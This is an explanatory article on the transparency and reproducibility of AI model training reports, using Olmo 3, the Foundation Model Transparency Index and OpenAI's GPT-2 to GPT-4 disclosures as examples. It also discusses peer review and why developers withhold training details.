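# Transparency and reproducibility of AI model training reports

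## How a large model is trained and what a training report records

A training report is any document in which the developer of an AI model describes how it made the model. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish such documents with their major releases, under names like "system card" or "model card", and university and non-profit groups publish longer ones. Customers, researchers and regulators rely on them to learn what data went into a model, how much computation its training took and how well it does on tests. Outsiders can check some of these statements in an afternoon, would need weeks on a thousand specialised chips to check others, and cannot check the rest at all.

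### From web pages to a released model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has documented the training of its Olmo models unusually fully, so they make a good running example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose larger version has 32 billion parameters.

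Training a large model starts with data. The Olmo team took 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It removed spam, adult pages, text in languages other than English, and pages full of symbols or repetition, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies reduced it to just under 10 billion, about one in 26 of the original documents.

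The team then chose the data mixture, which is the share of the training data that comes from each source. Web pages made up 76% of the total, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%. These shares differ considerably from those in the available data. The team had 137 billion tokens of code (a token is a word or a piece of one) and repeated them about three times to train on 409 billion, while nearly half of the filtered web text went unused. To find a good mixture, the team trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and fitted a formula that predicts test results from the mixture. This stage produces datasets and the code that filtered and mixed them.

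Pre-training comes next and takes most of the computing. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this over trillions of tokens. People choose certain settings beforehand, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, pre-training covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, the chips that do this arithmetic, and another 35 days on 1,024 of them. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, which is roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Two shorter stages followed, the first on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material heavy in mathematics and code, and the second on long documents.

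Besides the final weights, pre-training leaves behind the training code and its settings, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), and logs of the model's prediction error over time.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training makes it usable. Developers typically fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then show it pairs of better and worse answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Ettinger and colleagues ran these steps several times with different settings, such as four learning rates for fine-tuning, and kept the best results because, they write, the theory of post-training is less developed. After the first release, they continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days and published the result as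 Olmo 3.1. Post-training therefore produces example sets, preference pairs, scoring code and a checkpoint from each step, along with discarded attempts that readers may never learn about.

Throughout this process, developers evaluate the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They use the scores to make decisions during training as well as to advertise the result. A team can tune its choices to the tests, which is why the Olmo team kept four benchmarks out of its development decisions. The training data may also contain the test questions, a problem called contamination, which inflates the scores. Evaluation produces scores, the code that ran the tests and, if the developer keeps them, the model's individual answers.

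The last step is release, when the developer decides which of these things to make public. The whole Olmo run, from the start of training to the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, took about 56 days, and the authors estimate that it cost $2.75 million. This excludes the research on smaller models that produced the training recipe.

### Who writes the documents, and who checks them

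The technical report is the document that describes the engineering most closely. The developer writes and posts it without needing outside approval. Calling a document a technical report doesn't guarantee any particular contents, but the best ones follow the model through every stage. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Swiss model built by two universities and a supercomputing centre, and includes a retrospective on how the pre-training run went.

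*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and break down its test results by conditions such as age, sex or skin type. The worry was that people would use unsuitable models in policing, medicine or hiring. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) counts nine suggested sections, including metrics and ethical considerations, and notes that the two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Such a card was meant to help a buyer judge what a model is good for, not to explain how to build it. Today's cards are still summaries. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) promises developers "essential, summarized information". Google DeepMind's July card for a robotics model (2026) names the additional data only in general terms and refers the reader to the underlying model's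 card for the rest. Developers write the cards themselves, and quality varies. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis of a large number of model cards in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

A system card covers a model together with the safeguards around it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a description of the weights alone would leave out this difference. System cards are mostly about safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs past seventy pages, but its section on data and training takes up about one page and has only a single sentence on what the data was.

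System cards can include results from outside testers. OpenAI's card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Both examined how the finished model behaves, not how OpenAI trained it. The card also has a change log, which OpenAI used in September to correct its figures on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original test.

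A journal or conference paper is the only one of the five documents that people outside the developer normally review before publication, and they can demand changes. *LangFlow* (2026) reproduces the author checklist from NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The checklist covers whether the data and code are open, but under its rules reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for leaving out code unless the code is central to the contribution. Reviewers seldom have the chips to train anything, so they mostly just read the paper. A paper may also cover one technique rather than a whole product. For example, Ai2 announced in October 2026 that *Nature* had published the method behind Bolmo, its family of models that read raw bytes.

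The newest kind of document is the summary of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish on an official template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and consists largely of tick-boxes. The box for text reads "More than 10 trillion tokens", and the only public dataset that OpenAI names is Common Crawl. On some points, the form is still more specific than the data section of the system card. For example, OpenAI lists three of its earlier models as sources of synthetic data and confirms that it trained on interactions with its products. The provider fills in the form itself, with no field for an outside reviewer's findings. The form also has nothing on settings, code or training compute, since the requirement covers only training content.

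### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Besides documents, a developer can release some or all of the model itself. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its servers and the public uses the model through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. Xu and colleagues would add a published statement of the values that guided the model's behaviour, and they observe that even the strongest openly released models typically come as weights alone.

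The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also has a definition of open-source AI, which falls between open-weight and fully open. It requires developers to release the parameters and the complete code. It also requires them to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", but accepts that some data cannot be shared. A model can therefore count as open source even if nobody outside the developer has seen all of its training data.

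A model's weights do not show how the developer produced them. They are the final values after training on trillions of tokens, with no record of the adjustments made along the way. Someone who downloads the weights can see the architecture, run any test and train the model further. They may also be able to extract passages that the model has memorised. But they can't recover the list of documents, the filters, the order of the data or the runs that failed.

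Secret training data has already made some research harder to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading work on reinforcement learning starts from open-weight models whose earlier training data has not been released. If that data contained the test questions, rewards unrelated to the right answer can raise scores as much as accurate rewards do. Researchers who cannot search the data struggle to tell whether their method taught the model anything new or only brought out what it had already seen.

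Projects also release some parts of a training run and withhold others in less expected combinations. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes 48 runs with public recipes and test outputs but no public weights, because the team had clearance to release only a different set of 16 models. Even the Olmo data has a small gap, because the published training mixtures are reconstructions of what the program sampled during the run. Among the more open releases, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from every major stage, and *SwaFlow* (2026) comes with 386 saved training states and the order of the data, so anyone with the hardware can resume training from any of those points.

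### Repeating a run, replicating a finding, checking a claim

People often ask whether a model is "reproducible" as if that were one question. It is at least three.

A rerun checks whether somebody else can repeat the same run with the original data and code, while replication checks whether the finding holds up when an independent team tests it with its own data or code. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) draws nearly the same distinction, calling the two reproducibility and replicability, and warns that different disciplines use those words in contradictory ways. It expects a repeated computation to agree almost to the last digit in many cases, but treats replication as a looser judgement of how closely one result matches another.

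An open recipe also makes it possible to test the effect of changing one part of it. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model that has a different architecture from Olmo 3 but otherwise keeps to Olmo 3's published settings as far as possible, so that the two can be compared. This is close to a controlled comparison, in which two runs differ only in the feature under test, but the team also made some smaller changes, such as doubling the batch size (the amount of text used for each update to the model) in one stage.

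An outsider can often check a particular claim without training anything. *SwaFlow*'s released test code recomputes the model's prediction error from the weights. Sometimes arithmetic is enough. Ettinger and colleagues state that their larger model trained at 1,960 tokens per second per GPU. Over the days and GPUs they list for pre-training, that speed would cover about 6.9 trillion tokens, and they report 5.5 trillion. The shortfall of a fifth is plausible because they say the days include crashes and restarts. If the calculation had given three trillion, something would have been wrong with the report. Such checks make careless or invented figures easier to detect, though they don't prove that the run happened as described.

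Suppose a small laboratory trains a model called Wren, with 100 million parameters, on two billion tokens of children's stories. It claims that Wren scores 62% on a public reading test, and that presenting the easy stories first and the hard ones last raised the score by six points compared with shuffling them. The laboratory publishes the weights and code but not the stories, which belong to a publisher.

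Nobody else can rerun Wren's training, because nobody else has the stories. But another team can try to replicate the result by gathering its own stories, training one model on them in order and another on them shuffled, and comparing the two. By the rule of thumb above, each run needs about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a few hours on a single modern GPU. Anyone can also check the 62% score in minutes by downloading Wren and giving it the test. Getting the same score would confirm that claim but leave the claim about the order of the stories as uncertain as before.

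Suppose the publisher relents and the laboratory releases everything. Someone outside the laboratory repeats the run and gets 62% again. Then somebody searches the stories and finds a third of the test questions in a workbook at the back of one volume. The rerun reproduced the original run faithfully, including the contamination. Finding the problem required only access to the stories, not another training run, and the publisher could have given that access to one trusted inspector without making the stories public.

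## How much developers disclose today

Outsiders rarely get the access that would have exposed the contamination in Wren. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 large AI companies on what they disclose about their main models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with its test questions. Twelve still published test results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

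### One hundred indicators

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model). The third edition, published in December 2025, scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point with no partial credit. Thirty indicators cover the model, including its architecture, test results and risks. Another 36 cover what happens once people use it, including the number of users and the protection of whistleblowers. The remaining 34, which Wan and colleagues call upstream indicators, cover what went into the model and bear most directly on whether anyone could train it again.

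Twenty of the upstream indicators are about data. To score on all of them, a company has to name its five largest sources of each kind of data, such as public datasets, licensed material, users' conversations and synthetic text, and give details such as how it paid the people who wrote examples. It also has to explain how and why it processed the data, state the total size and the mix of languages and subjects, let a third party see the data directly, and describe the data well enough for an outsider to replicate it.

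Nine more indicators are about computing: the training compute of the final run, the total compute including experiments, the length of the run, the chips, the computing provider, energy, carbon, water, and how the company divides its computing among teams. The last five cover the stages of training, the objective of each stage, the training code, the organisation chart and the total cost.

The team contacted 23 companies in spring 2025. Seven agreed to write a report answering every indicator. The team considered six others too important to leave out, among them Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, so it compiled reports on them from public documents. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude searched the same sources in parallel. For each company, the agent found information that people had missed on 8 to 17 indicators and missed information that they had found on 4 to 16. It added almost nothing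 on the upstream indicators, where the answer tends to be deep inside one long technical document.

Two team members then separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. After that, the companies could contest the results. On average, they clarified or updated their answers on 19 indicators and gained almost ten points, nearly a quarter of the average final score. A company's result therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the exercise.

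| Company | Model scored in 2025 | 2024 total | 2025 total | Data properties (of 5) | Computing (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 64 | 95 | 5 | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 56 | 72 | 2 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 75 | 66 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 51 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 41 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 49 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
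| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | – | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 60 | 31 | 1 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | – | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 55 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | – | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | – | 14 | 0 | 1 |

The companies fall into three groups by score. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, average 78. Seven companies in the middle, including most of the best-known developers, average 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI average 15. Scores vary most on the upstream indicators, where IBM earned all 34 points, Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three.

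IBM's score shows that a company can answer these questions and stay in business, at least if it isn't competing to build the most capable model. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that IBM is the only company that describes its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one that gives outside parties such as auditors access to it. IBM also itemised the costs of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model, reporting a total of $10 million, of which only $2 million went to the final pre-training run. Wan and colleagues disclose that Stanford has partnerships with IBM and Google, and state that these did not affect the scoring.

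Companies can release a model's weights while disclosing little about its training. The five companies with open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are much better known, all scored below the overall average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

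### How much of the fall is real

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The team changed its method between each year's scoring and the next, so the rise and fall may not reflect changes in how much developers disclose.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index relied entirely on public sources in 2023. In 2024 its team asked companies to write their own reports, which disclosed new facts on about 17 indicators each. Much of the rise in scores came from these disclosures. For the 2025 edition, only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74%, according to the project's own website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that didn't. Some of this gap reflects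 how open the companies are anyway, but it was much smaller, at 4.6 points against 3.5, on six indicators where a company can earn the point only by making something public, such as the weights or a change log.

The companies in the index also changed, which explains part of the 17-point fall in the average score. The nine companies in both editions fell six points, from an average of about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. Four newcomers with an average below 22 pulled the 2025 figure down from 49 to 41, and the remaining two or three points come from companies that left the index.

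The six-point fall reflects changes in the indicators as well as in disclosure. Only nine indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the team rewrote, split or merged older ones to make the other 36. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities very broadly, but now it has to list those it specifically trained for during post-training. Others became easier. A company now has to name only its five largest data sources of each kind, and it can earn some points by stating that another party, such as its cloud provider, holds the figure. IBM's score still rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16 under the new indicators.

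The largest falls in score between the 2024 and 2025 editions were 37 points for Mistral, 29 for Meta and 14 for OpenAI. Mistral's score fell partly because the 2024 edition covered an open-weight model and the 2025 edition a closed one. Specific facts that companies have stopped disclosing are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) and its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) in 2024, but gave neither a year later. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta disclosed the number of chips used to train Llama 2, but only the type of chip and the total hours for Llama 4, and it published no technical report for Llama 4.

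No new edition had appeared by early December 2026, although Wan and colleagues published the 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The latest scores therefore describe models that the companies and the team chose in May 2025, which are now several generations old. The scores also predate the training-content summaries that European law now requires, so a new edition could well show more disclosure about data.

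### Forty reports, read by language models

The index team credits a company for information wherever it appears, including in answers written for the index. *The novelty exposed* (2026), by Bahaeddin Türkoğlu, a researcher at Ankara University, examines only technical reports. It covers what developers of open-weight models present as new, whether they test it, and whether they disclose enough for anyone to repeat the training.

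The sample comes from Hugging Face's transformers library, a standard collection of code for running models, which contained 171 architectures for generating text on 13 November 2026. Türkoğlu excluded the 80 that had no linked paper, which removed the least documented models. He also excluded papers that were published before 2020, covered a single component or did not name the model. That left 64, from which he drew 40 at random, stratified by year. Only 12 of the 40 date from 2025 or 2026, and nine date from 2020 to 2022, when most of these models were small research projects. The results therefore describe several years of reporting and not just current practice.

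Türkoğlu used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to code each report independently. They had to support every answer with an exact quotation and a page number. A script confirmed that each quotation was in the report, which would catch invented quotations but not misread ones. Of the 104 novelty claims the two models found, 51 appeared on both lists and 53 on only one. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled the disagreements, and no human has checked the coding.

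Of 40 reports, 28 claimed that some part of their architecture or training was new, making 73 such claims in total. Nineteen of the claims (26%) came with a controlled comparison at the same model size, data and number of tokens. Another 20 came with a comparison in which other things also changed, and 34 came with no comparison. Eleven of the 28 reports gave a controlled comparison for at least one claim, and four gave one for every claim. A single report can change these figures considerably. LongCat-Flash's, for example, makes nine of the claims, none with a controlled comparison.

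Only four of the 40 reports described more than one training run or gave the variation between runs, and all four were published before 2024. Without a second run, readers can't tell whether a small improvement is due to chance. Twenty-two reports copied at least some of the scores for competing models from other documents, where the test conditions may have been different.

Twenty-nine reports gave the number of training tokens, and twelve gave the compute. Two described the data mixture fully enough for someone else to rebuild it. Only the OLMoE report gave all three.

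The study's count of two reports with rebuildable data mixtures is its least reliable figure. The coders disagreed about the mixture in ten of the 40 reports. They agreed on the other 30, but even careless coders would agree most of the time if nearly every report fell into the same category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this using the formula (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Here p is 0.75 and kappa is 0.30, which implies that c is about 0.64. The coders got less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for the type of comparison behind each claim, and between 0.73 and 0.88 for everything else. The true number of rebuildable mixtures could easily be one or five, but is very unlikely to be twenty.

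### Changes that fail when someone retests them

Türkoğlu repeatedly points out that an untested claim may still be true. But the missing comparisons matter because the evidence is that most published improvements don't carry over to other settings.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the Transformer, and researchers have proposed many modifications to it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 40 of them in one codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did help were either minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. Narang and colleagues suspected that many gains depend on details of the original implementation.

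Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer modifications and a larger model of 1.2 billion parameters. (They count 20 by including the unmodified baseline.) Every run used the same data and training settings. They trained the baseline three times with different random seeds, and its average score on 12 benchmarks ranged from 48.2% to 48.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. However, a few of 19 modifications will look good by luck, and after a correction for this only two remained, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of those two broke down in all three attempts.

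Five modifications made the model significantly worse. One of them raised prediction error, the usual measure, by only 2.4% but lowered the model's benchmark performance by 16 points. A developer who reported only prediction error could have presented that change as nearly harmless.

Zhao and colleagues chose the modifications themselves, so "most" applies only to that selection, not to all published modifications. They also didn't tune the settings for each modification, which may have made some perform worse, and an estimate of chance variation from three runs is rough. But the two studies tested different modifications, at different sizes and with different measures, and reached the same conclusion. The presence of a new component in a successful model is therefore weak evidence that the component helped. Producing the missing evidence doesn't always take much compute, since each of the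 smaller runs took about 16 hours on eight chips.

### Seven rules and two reports

Türkoğlu proposes seven rules for reports on new models. The first five match things he counted, and he supports the last two only with argument. He applies the rules to OLMoE, a 2024 model from Ai2, and to Mistral 7B, a 2023 model from the French company Mistral.

| Rule | Reports that did this | OLMoE | Mistral 7B |
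|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Give a controlled comparison for each part presented as new, or state that there was none | 4 of the 28 with such claims | Yes | No |
| 2. Report more than one run, or state that there was only one | 4 of 40 | No | No |
| 3. Rerun rival models under one test setup, and mark any copied scores | 8 of 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Make the model available for outside evaluation, and report any results | 8 of 40 | No | Yes |
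| 5. Give the data mixture, token count and compute | 1 of 40 | Yes | No |
| 6. Separate new parts from adopted ones, and give the origin and usual name of each adopted part | Not counted | Not scored | Not scored |
| 7. Describe how the code differs from that of the closest public model | Not counted | Not scored | Not scored |

The OLMoE team made four claims about its design and ran a controlled comparison for each. One finding was that a component called a shared expert did not help. The report includes a table of the data mixture and gives the token count (5.133 trillion) and the hardware (256 chips for about ten days). It includes no outside evaluation. It also doesn't give the number of runs behind the results, so readers can't tell how stable those results are.

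Mistral reran every rival model through its own tests and mentions an independent human evaluation in its report, so readers know where the scores came from. But the report discloses nothing about the training data, the number of tokens or the compute. It also highlights two features of the attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another, without testing what either contributed.

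Those two features also show that the count of 73 claims is uncertain. The coding lists two untested novelty claims for Mistral 7B, but in the worked comparison Türkoğlu treats both features as adopted parts because the company credited earlier papers for them.

Several of the rules require little more than honesty. Developers can state that a result comes from a single run without doing any extra computing, but few do, presumably because it makes the result look weaker. Rule 7 is also easy to follow, because the differences are often tiny. In the library's code, the attention component of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from that of Meta's Llama by two added lines and two changed ones, plus a switch that is off by default. Four lines can still affect training a great deal, and readers can test their effect if they know which lines they are.

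### High scores without reproducible models

A developer can score well on the index without making its model reproducible, because points in one area can offset missing points in another, while reproducing a training run requires all of its ingredients. AI21 Labs came third with 66 points. It earned 11 of the 12 points for explaining how it acquired data but none of the five for the size, make-up and availability of that data, so nobody could rebuild the training set from what it disclosed. Writer came second with 72 points, although it released neither its weights nor its training code.

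In principle, a company could score 95 out of 100, equal to IBM's record, without disclosing enough for anyone outside to repeat its training run. It would meet every indicator except the five that cover outside access to the data, a replicable description of it, the techniques for processing it, the training code and the detailed architecture. IBM met all five, but the scorers judged its descriptions and did not try to rebuild the data or train the model, so the score doesn't establish that someone could.

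How open a company looks also depends on the questions asked. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes 21 questions based on the EU AI Act's documentation criteria. The larger Apertus model, from the generation before *Apertus 1.5*, scored 38 out of 42 on these questions, the highest of 39 models. Open-weight models from OpenAI and Meta scored 31, or 74% of the maximum, while the same two companies earned 35% and 31% on the Stanford index. The two assessments cover different models as well as different questions, so neither result is wrong.

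The index covers only companies, so it leaves out fully open models from universities and non-profits. These models might not score especially well if they were included. SwaFlow's developers released more of their training run than any company on the index is known to have released for its main model. But a research group without a product has little to report about its largest customers, government contracts or enforcement of usage policies, and those indicators count as much as the ones on data.

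Türkoğlu's coding contains a similar case. The report on Ai2's first OLMo model met none of the measured items that applied to it, and the coders recorded no description of its data mixture, but Ai2 had released the training data and code. Coding based only on the report doesn't count a dataset published alongside it. Because agreement on this item was so low, the coders may also have missed something in the text.

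## Why most large models had no independent review

Developers can leave so much out of a technical report because nobody outside the company has to approve it before it appears. Nature's *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), an editorial published that September, objected that none of the most widely used language models had faced independent peer review in a research journal. *Nature* had just published a reviewed paper on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the journal's editors wanted other developers to do the same.

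### How far the claim holds

Referees had already examined several large models. The best known is GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which describes the model, appeared at that year's NeurIPS conference. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so a claim about review must be worded carefully, because one that covers only journals leaves out much of the field's peer review.

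NeurIPS has made its reviews of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) public. Three of the four referees marked the work as reproducible. The fourth marked it as not reproducible and called it "virtually irreproducible by all but a few major players". One of the three praised the authors for "providing every detail necessary to reproduce the results", but later wrote that the details were enough "to understand (if not reproduce)" the experiments. The referees seem to have answered different questions, with some judging how well the paper described the experiments and one judging whether anybody could repeat them.

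The referees still had objections. One wanted the authors to admit in the main text, and not only in an appendix, that a bug had let some test data leak into the training data. Another complained about cherry-picked examples. The NeurIPS meta-review, which sums up the case for a decision, lists the lack of reproducibility as a limitation but recommends acceptance.

Two Google models also went through review. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang et al., 2022) described a model three times the size of GPT-3, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the reviewed version in 2023. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi et al., 2023), published in *Nature*, presented Med-PaLM, a medical version of PaLM. Much of that paper is about a new set of medical questions and a method for people to grade the answers.

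A looser version of the editors' claim, that R1 was the first major language model to be peer reviewed, is therefore hard to defend. Elizabeth Gibney made this claim, with some hedging, in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), but R1 wasn't the first if either GPT-3 or PaLM counts as major.

The peer-reviewed papers on Med-PaLM, PaLM and GPT-3 are only partial exceptions. The public could not use Med-PaLM, and Google replaced PaLM with PaLM 2 in the year the PaLM paper appeared in a journal. GPT-3 was a commercial product, but its referees saw an account only of its pre-training, not of the post-training that later turned its successors into ChatGPT. For Claude, Gemini, and GPT-4 and its successors, the developers wrote and posted the main public accounts of training themselves. Outside testers have examined only how some of these models behave.

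### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI used to publish much more. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* but withheld the weights, the dataset and the training code because it worried that people would use the full model to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and quoted the prediction in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It still disclosed that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had trained on eight million web pages, and that it had picked pages whose links had earned at least three points from users of the discussion site Reddit.

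OpenAI then released progressively larger versions and published the full model in November 2019. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had not seen anyone do it.

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model, but it published a more detailed paper. According to the referees' summaries, the paper covered eight model sizes, five named data sources, 300 billion training tokens, how the data was filtered and the compute used for each model. By the usual rule of thumb, training the largest model took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so readers could check whether the published figure was plausible.

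Meta went further when it set out to match GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of the same size, and Meta released the training code and the engineers' logbook from the run. Training took about two months on 992 GPUs. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. When the prediction error shot up, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also tried a different optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights, but switched back when progress stalled.

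A cleaned-up description of the method would omit all of this, even though it affected the result and the cost. If the run covered the 300 billion tokens in its planned learning-rate schedule, the chips would have needed only about 25 days at their top reported speed. Zhang and colleagues suspected that other developers leave such changes out because testing each one properly would take far more compute.

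OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published ten months later, stated that GPT-4 was a Transformer trained on public and licensed data and then on human feedback. It gave no further details of the architecture, number of parameters, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | 175 billion | Withheld |
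| Data | 8 million web pages, with the method of selection | Five named sources | Named datasets, about 180 billion tokens | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Compute or hardware | Not in the announcement | Compute for each model | 992 GPUs and a log of the run | Withheld |
| Weights | Withheld, then released within nine months | Withheld | Available to researchers on request | Withheld |

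In 2019 OpenAI withheld things that others could have used, such as the weights. By 2023 it was also withholding basic facts about the model, so outsiders can't check even the claims it chose to make. For example, one of the main results in the GPT-4 report is a prediction of the model's final prediction error from much smaller models, which OpenAI says was very accurate. OpenAI fitted the formula L = aCᵇ + c, where L is the final error, C is the training compute and the other letters are constants, to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But the chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the error was measured on OpenAI's own private code. Other laboratories can therefore see that the curve fits but can't compare it with their own models.

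OpenAI reported some embarrassing facts, including that parts of one benchmark had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. It therefore left that benchmark out of its results, but readers have to trust that it found every such case.

### Competition and misuse

OpenAI said it withheld details about GPT-4 because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". These reasons may not be the whole explanation, but there is independent evidence that both concerns were real.

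When a company publishes how it trained a model, its rivals can use the method. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Gibney that almost all of the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. Publishing also earned DeepSeek a reputation, but a company that already leads the market needs that less and so has less reason to publish.

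Submitting a paper also means showing it to strangers before publication. NeurIPS forbids referees to share a submission or use its ideas before they are public. Its rules on institutional conflicts exclude reviewers who work, or recently worked, at an author's institution, but not those who work for a competitor. The paper becomes public once the conference accepts it, so confidentiality during review protects a trade secret for only a few months.

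OpenAI had acted on the same concern about misuse four years earlier, which somewhat hurt its reputation. In 2019, Ai2, the non-profit behind Olmo, worked with the University of Washington on a similar text generator called Grover, and the researchers also did not release the large versions at first. Oren Etzioni, who then ran Ai2, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

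The misuse argument makes much more sense for weights than for descriptions. Someone with GPT-2's weights could start producing spam the same day, but someone who knows GPT-4's parameter count still needs the data, the code and a very large number of chips to build a similar model. In 2023, OpenAI did not explain which of the withheld details would be dangerous, or to whom.

OpenAI also wrote that it was committed to independent auditing and planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. This would have allowed independent review without publication. There is little public evidence of any such arrangement covering training data, and the 2025 transparency index gave OpenAI no credit for one.

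### Motives that others infer

Critics often suspect that developers hide their training data for fear of copyright suits. This is an inference, since OpenAI did not list that fear among its reasons for withholding GPT-4's training data, but the incentive is easy to demonstrate.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued the company over the books it had used. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training a model on books was fair use and so didn't require the authors' permission, but that this did not excuse the company for building a permanent library of pirated copies. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars over how it had obtained the books, or about 3,000 dollars for each of roughly half a million books. A frank section on data sources, which a referee might ask for, would have shown the authors where to look.

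Peer review can require this sort of statement. The NeurIPS author checklist for 2026 includes a question on whether authors have credited the owners of existing data and respected the licences. For scraped data, they should give the source's copyright and terms of service. Authors may answer no and explain that they could not find a licence, but a company's lawyers would probably be reluctant to put that in writing about several trillion words.

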